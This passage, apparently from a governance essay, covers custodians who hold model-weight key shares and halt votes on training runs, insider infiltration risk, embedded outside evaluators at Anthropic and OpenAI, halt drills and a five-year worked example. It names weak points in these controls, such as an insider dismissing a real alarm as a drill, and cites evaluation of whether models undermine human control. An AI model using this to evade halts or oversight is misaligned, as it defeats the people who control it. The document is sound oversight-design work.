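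A two-year probation would not have stopped Tan, who had worked on the project for longer than that before releasing the backdoor. Looking for suspicious behaviour might not have helped either. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that Tan's pattern of work is still hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic, honest contributor's. An AI company can at least check a candidate's identity, which a volunteer project often cannot, but a spy may apply under a real name.

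The company can limit what any one successor can do. Suppose one new custodian in 50 is secretly working for an attacker. A group of seven with a 10% annual departure rate makes about 3.5 replacements in five years, so the chance of admitting at least one infiltrator is about 7%. Vetting that caught half of them would reduce this to about 3.4%. Requiring two people to agree helps much more, because the chance of admitting two infiltrators is only about 0.2%. That figure assumes appointments are independent. An infiltrator who helps choose the next custodian could bring in an accomplice, which is a reason not to let custodians choose their own successors.

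The fake accounts also created the demand that Tan then met. A company can guard against this by choosing reserve custodians before a vacancy arises and by rejecting candidates whose main supporters are the people complaining about the delay. A new custodian should not also take charge of the alarms. Tan had become the main contact for the outside testing service, so Tan was well placed to weaken it.

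### What outside assessors can do

Freund found the xz backdoor by luck. AI companies already invited outside researchers to look for problems in their models, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of these researchers work inside the companies.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic argued that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and have access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it also decides what belongs in those categories. METR still has more freedom than it had for its *Frontier Risk Report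 (February to March 2026)*, when companies had to approve any non-public information before publication.

METR published its first results under such terms in November. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could therefore question Anthropic's judgement in public, although readers could not check much of METR's reasoning.

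A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the redacted details could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

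OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Their assignments and terms differ, as shown by Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

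| Assessor | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
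| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves its staff; cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation,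 so frightened employees are unlikely to speak.

OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

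None of these assessors is a custodian, because no decision needs their consent. If all six METR employees at Anthropic thought a training run was dangerous, the run could still continue. SE Gyges makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

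Gyges's charge about METR's independence is weaker than the one about its authority. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In August, it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. METR also disagreed with Anthropic on an important point in its November review. But Gyges is right about authority, because a public disagreement does not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

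It may be better to let assessors trigger a decision than to give them a vote, because an assessor with a vote would have to judge decisions it had helped to make. An assessor's written warning would go straight to the halt custodians, and the run would stop unless they voted within a day. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce has part of this. Transluce can raise concerns with the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also receives Transluce's unredacted findings and can halt a release. But OpenAI has published no rule requiring the committee to vote when it gets a warning.

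### Testing whether custodians can act

The easiest test to run is a contact check. Once a month, at a random hour, each custodian receives a message and must answer through a secure channel within a set time, such as an hour. Someone who misses one check in five still has about a 7% chance of answering twelve in a row, so a perfect year is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The check also cannot show whether a custodian would vote against the company.

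An unannounced halt drill tests more, as long as it measures the time from the alarm until the job stops. OpenAI's failed shutdown of September 20 would have passed a drill that timed only the acknowledgement.

A drill could work as follows:

1. An outside assessor picks a real but unimportant training job and feeds a realistic false alarm into the monitoring system.
2. The assessor records when the alarm appears, when someone acknowledges it and when enough custodians have voted to halt.
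3. The assessor also records when the order reaches the machines and when the last part of the job stops.
4. The custodians then practise the vote to restart.

The separate times show where a delay occurred. Four drills a year that each stopped a job for two hours would take up eight of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.09%. The greater risk is that custodians may take alarms less seriously if most of them are false. An insider could also dismiss a real alarm as a drill, so nobody should be allowed to call off a halt for that reason until the job has stopped.

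Some drills should test whether fear stops custodians from acting, as well as how quickly they act. A senior manager could phone the custodians and read from a script urging them to let the run continue. This would still not reproduce the pressure of stopping the company's most important run.

People who hold shares of a key to model weights should prove every year that their shares work. They can do this without opening the weights by jointly decrypting a harmless file that the company has encrypted for the same key. Under a 4-of-7 rule, two sessions with different groups of four can test all seven shares. The group should also practise rebuilding a missing share for a reserve custodian. These sessions carry a risk, because an attacker can learn from them when a quorum's equipment will be in use.

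### Counting usable seats

A company could publish three numbers for each group of custodians: how many are in office, how many of those are reachable, and how many of the reachable ones are independent. A group with seven custodians in office, six who answered the latest checks, and five of those six independent would report 7/6/5. The last number is the one to compare with the quorum.

Custodians should not count as independent if they hold shares in the company, work for one of its investors or can lose their seats because of a vote. Two people who rely on the same account or employer should count as one. Under this rule, Multichain's servers would have counted as one.

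IANA's public list of custodians lets outsiders count departures, but it does not show who would answer a call today. An AI company could publish figures on the custodians of its weights without naming them, and have an outside assessor certify the figures. Even these figures might help an attacker by revealing when a group was weak, so the company could publish them only every three months and give the assessor the current ones.

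The readings need to have consequences that the company sets in advance. If each halt custodian again has a 30% chance of failing to act, a two-vote halt fails in about 0.4% of emergencies with seven usable custodians, 1% with six, 3% with five, 8% with four and 22% with three. A company might reasonably choose these responses:

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| A weights custodian leaves, loses a share or may have copied one | Refresh the shares the same day |
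| A weights custodian misses two contact checks in a row | Refresh the shares without that person and call a reserve |
| Someone has used the weights without a recorded approval | Pause all access, change the key and investigate |
| Only four usable halt custodians | Start no new high-risk runs |
| Three or fewer usable halt custodians | Pause high-risk runs already under way |
| A halt drill exceeds its time limit | Pause high-risk runs until a repeat drill succeeds |

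Restarting takes four votes, so a pause caused by a shortage of halt custodians lasts until the appointers fill enough seats. Having reserves ready keeps that pause short. When the number of independent custodians is close to a limit, managers will be tempted to count one whose independence is doubtful, so someone else should do the counting.

### An illustration over five years

In this example, an imaginary company splits the key to its model weights among seven people, any four of whom can use it. Seven other people can halt training runs with two votes and restart them with four. Each group has two trained reserves. Outsiders make all the appointments, except that staff elect two members of the halt group. The counts list filled seats, reachable custodians and independent custodians, in that order.

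| Year | Event | Weights group | Halt group | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both groups are full | 7/7/7 | 7/7/7 | Begin monthly contact checks and regular drills |
| 1 | Two weights custodians resign | 5/5/5 | 7/7/7 | Refresh the same day, then seat the two reserves one at a time |
| 2 | A weights custodian accepts a job at a rival | 7/7/6, then 6/6/6 | 7/7/7 | End the custodian's role at once, refresh, check past use of the weights and seat a reserve |
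| 3 | The company dismisses a halt custodian who had objected to a run | 7/7/7 | 6/6/5 | Keep the run halted and send the case to an outside reviewer |
| 4 | The chief executive proposes a new restart rule | 7/7/7 | 7/7/7 | Test the rule with empty seats before anyone votes on it |

In year 1, the five remaining weights custodians can still refresh their shares, which takes four people. If two more had left first, the remaining three would have been locked out. After the refresh, the two who left can use their copies of the old shares only if two current custodians secretly kept theirs. The outside appointers recruit new reserves as soon as the first two reserves take their seats.

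The weights custodian who leaves in year 2 gives a month's notice. During that month, the custodian still holds a seat and answers every check but is no longer independent of a competitor, so the third number falls before the seat is empty. Waiting until the last working day to refresh the shares would leave this custodian's share usable for the whole month. Any copy of the share the custodian keeps cannot be combined with the shares that left in year 1. If the company finds in the logs that the custodian copied the weights themselves, refreshing the shares cannot help, and the company has to treat the case as a theft.

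In year 3, two halt custodians stop a run. One of them, an employee elected by the staff, then loses their job for allegedly sharing confidential information. The reviewer has 30 days to decide whether the evidence also justifies removing that person from the halt group. The seat counts as empty until the reviewer decides. The other elected employee remains in office but no longer counts as independent, because they have just seen what may happen to someone who objects.

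With five usable custodians, other runs don't have to pause. A reserve fills the disputed seat and may vote to halt but not to restart. Restarting still takes four votes from the other six, so the company cannot make a restart easier by dismissing an opponent and waiting for a friendlier successor. The reviewer finds the evidence too weak, and the dismissed employee returns to the seat as an outsider, paid from the custodians' budget. The reviewer also confirms that the other employee's seat is protected, and the count returns to 7/7/7.

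In year 4, the chief executive argues that the halt delayed the company by weeks and proposes letting a majority of the custodians in office restart a run. With all seven seats full, a restart would still take four votes. With three seats empty, it would take only three, and with four empty, it would take two. The new rule would therefore matter only when seats were empty, and it would benefit whoever had kept them empty.

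Such a change requires 60 days' public notice, the consent of the outside trust and five votes in the halt group under the company's rules. The chief executive has no vote, and a new rule cannot apply to a run already halted. The custodians reject the proposal but agree that the delay was a problem, so they shorten the deadline for holding a restart vote.

At the end of year 5, both groups are full. An identical company that had never replaced a custodian or refreshed the shares would have only four weights custodians left. They could still open the weights, so the arrangement might appear to work. But one more departure would lock them out, and if the three former custodians had kept their shares, they could open the weights with the help of just one current custodian.
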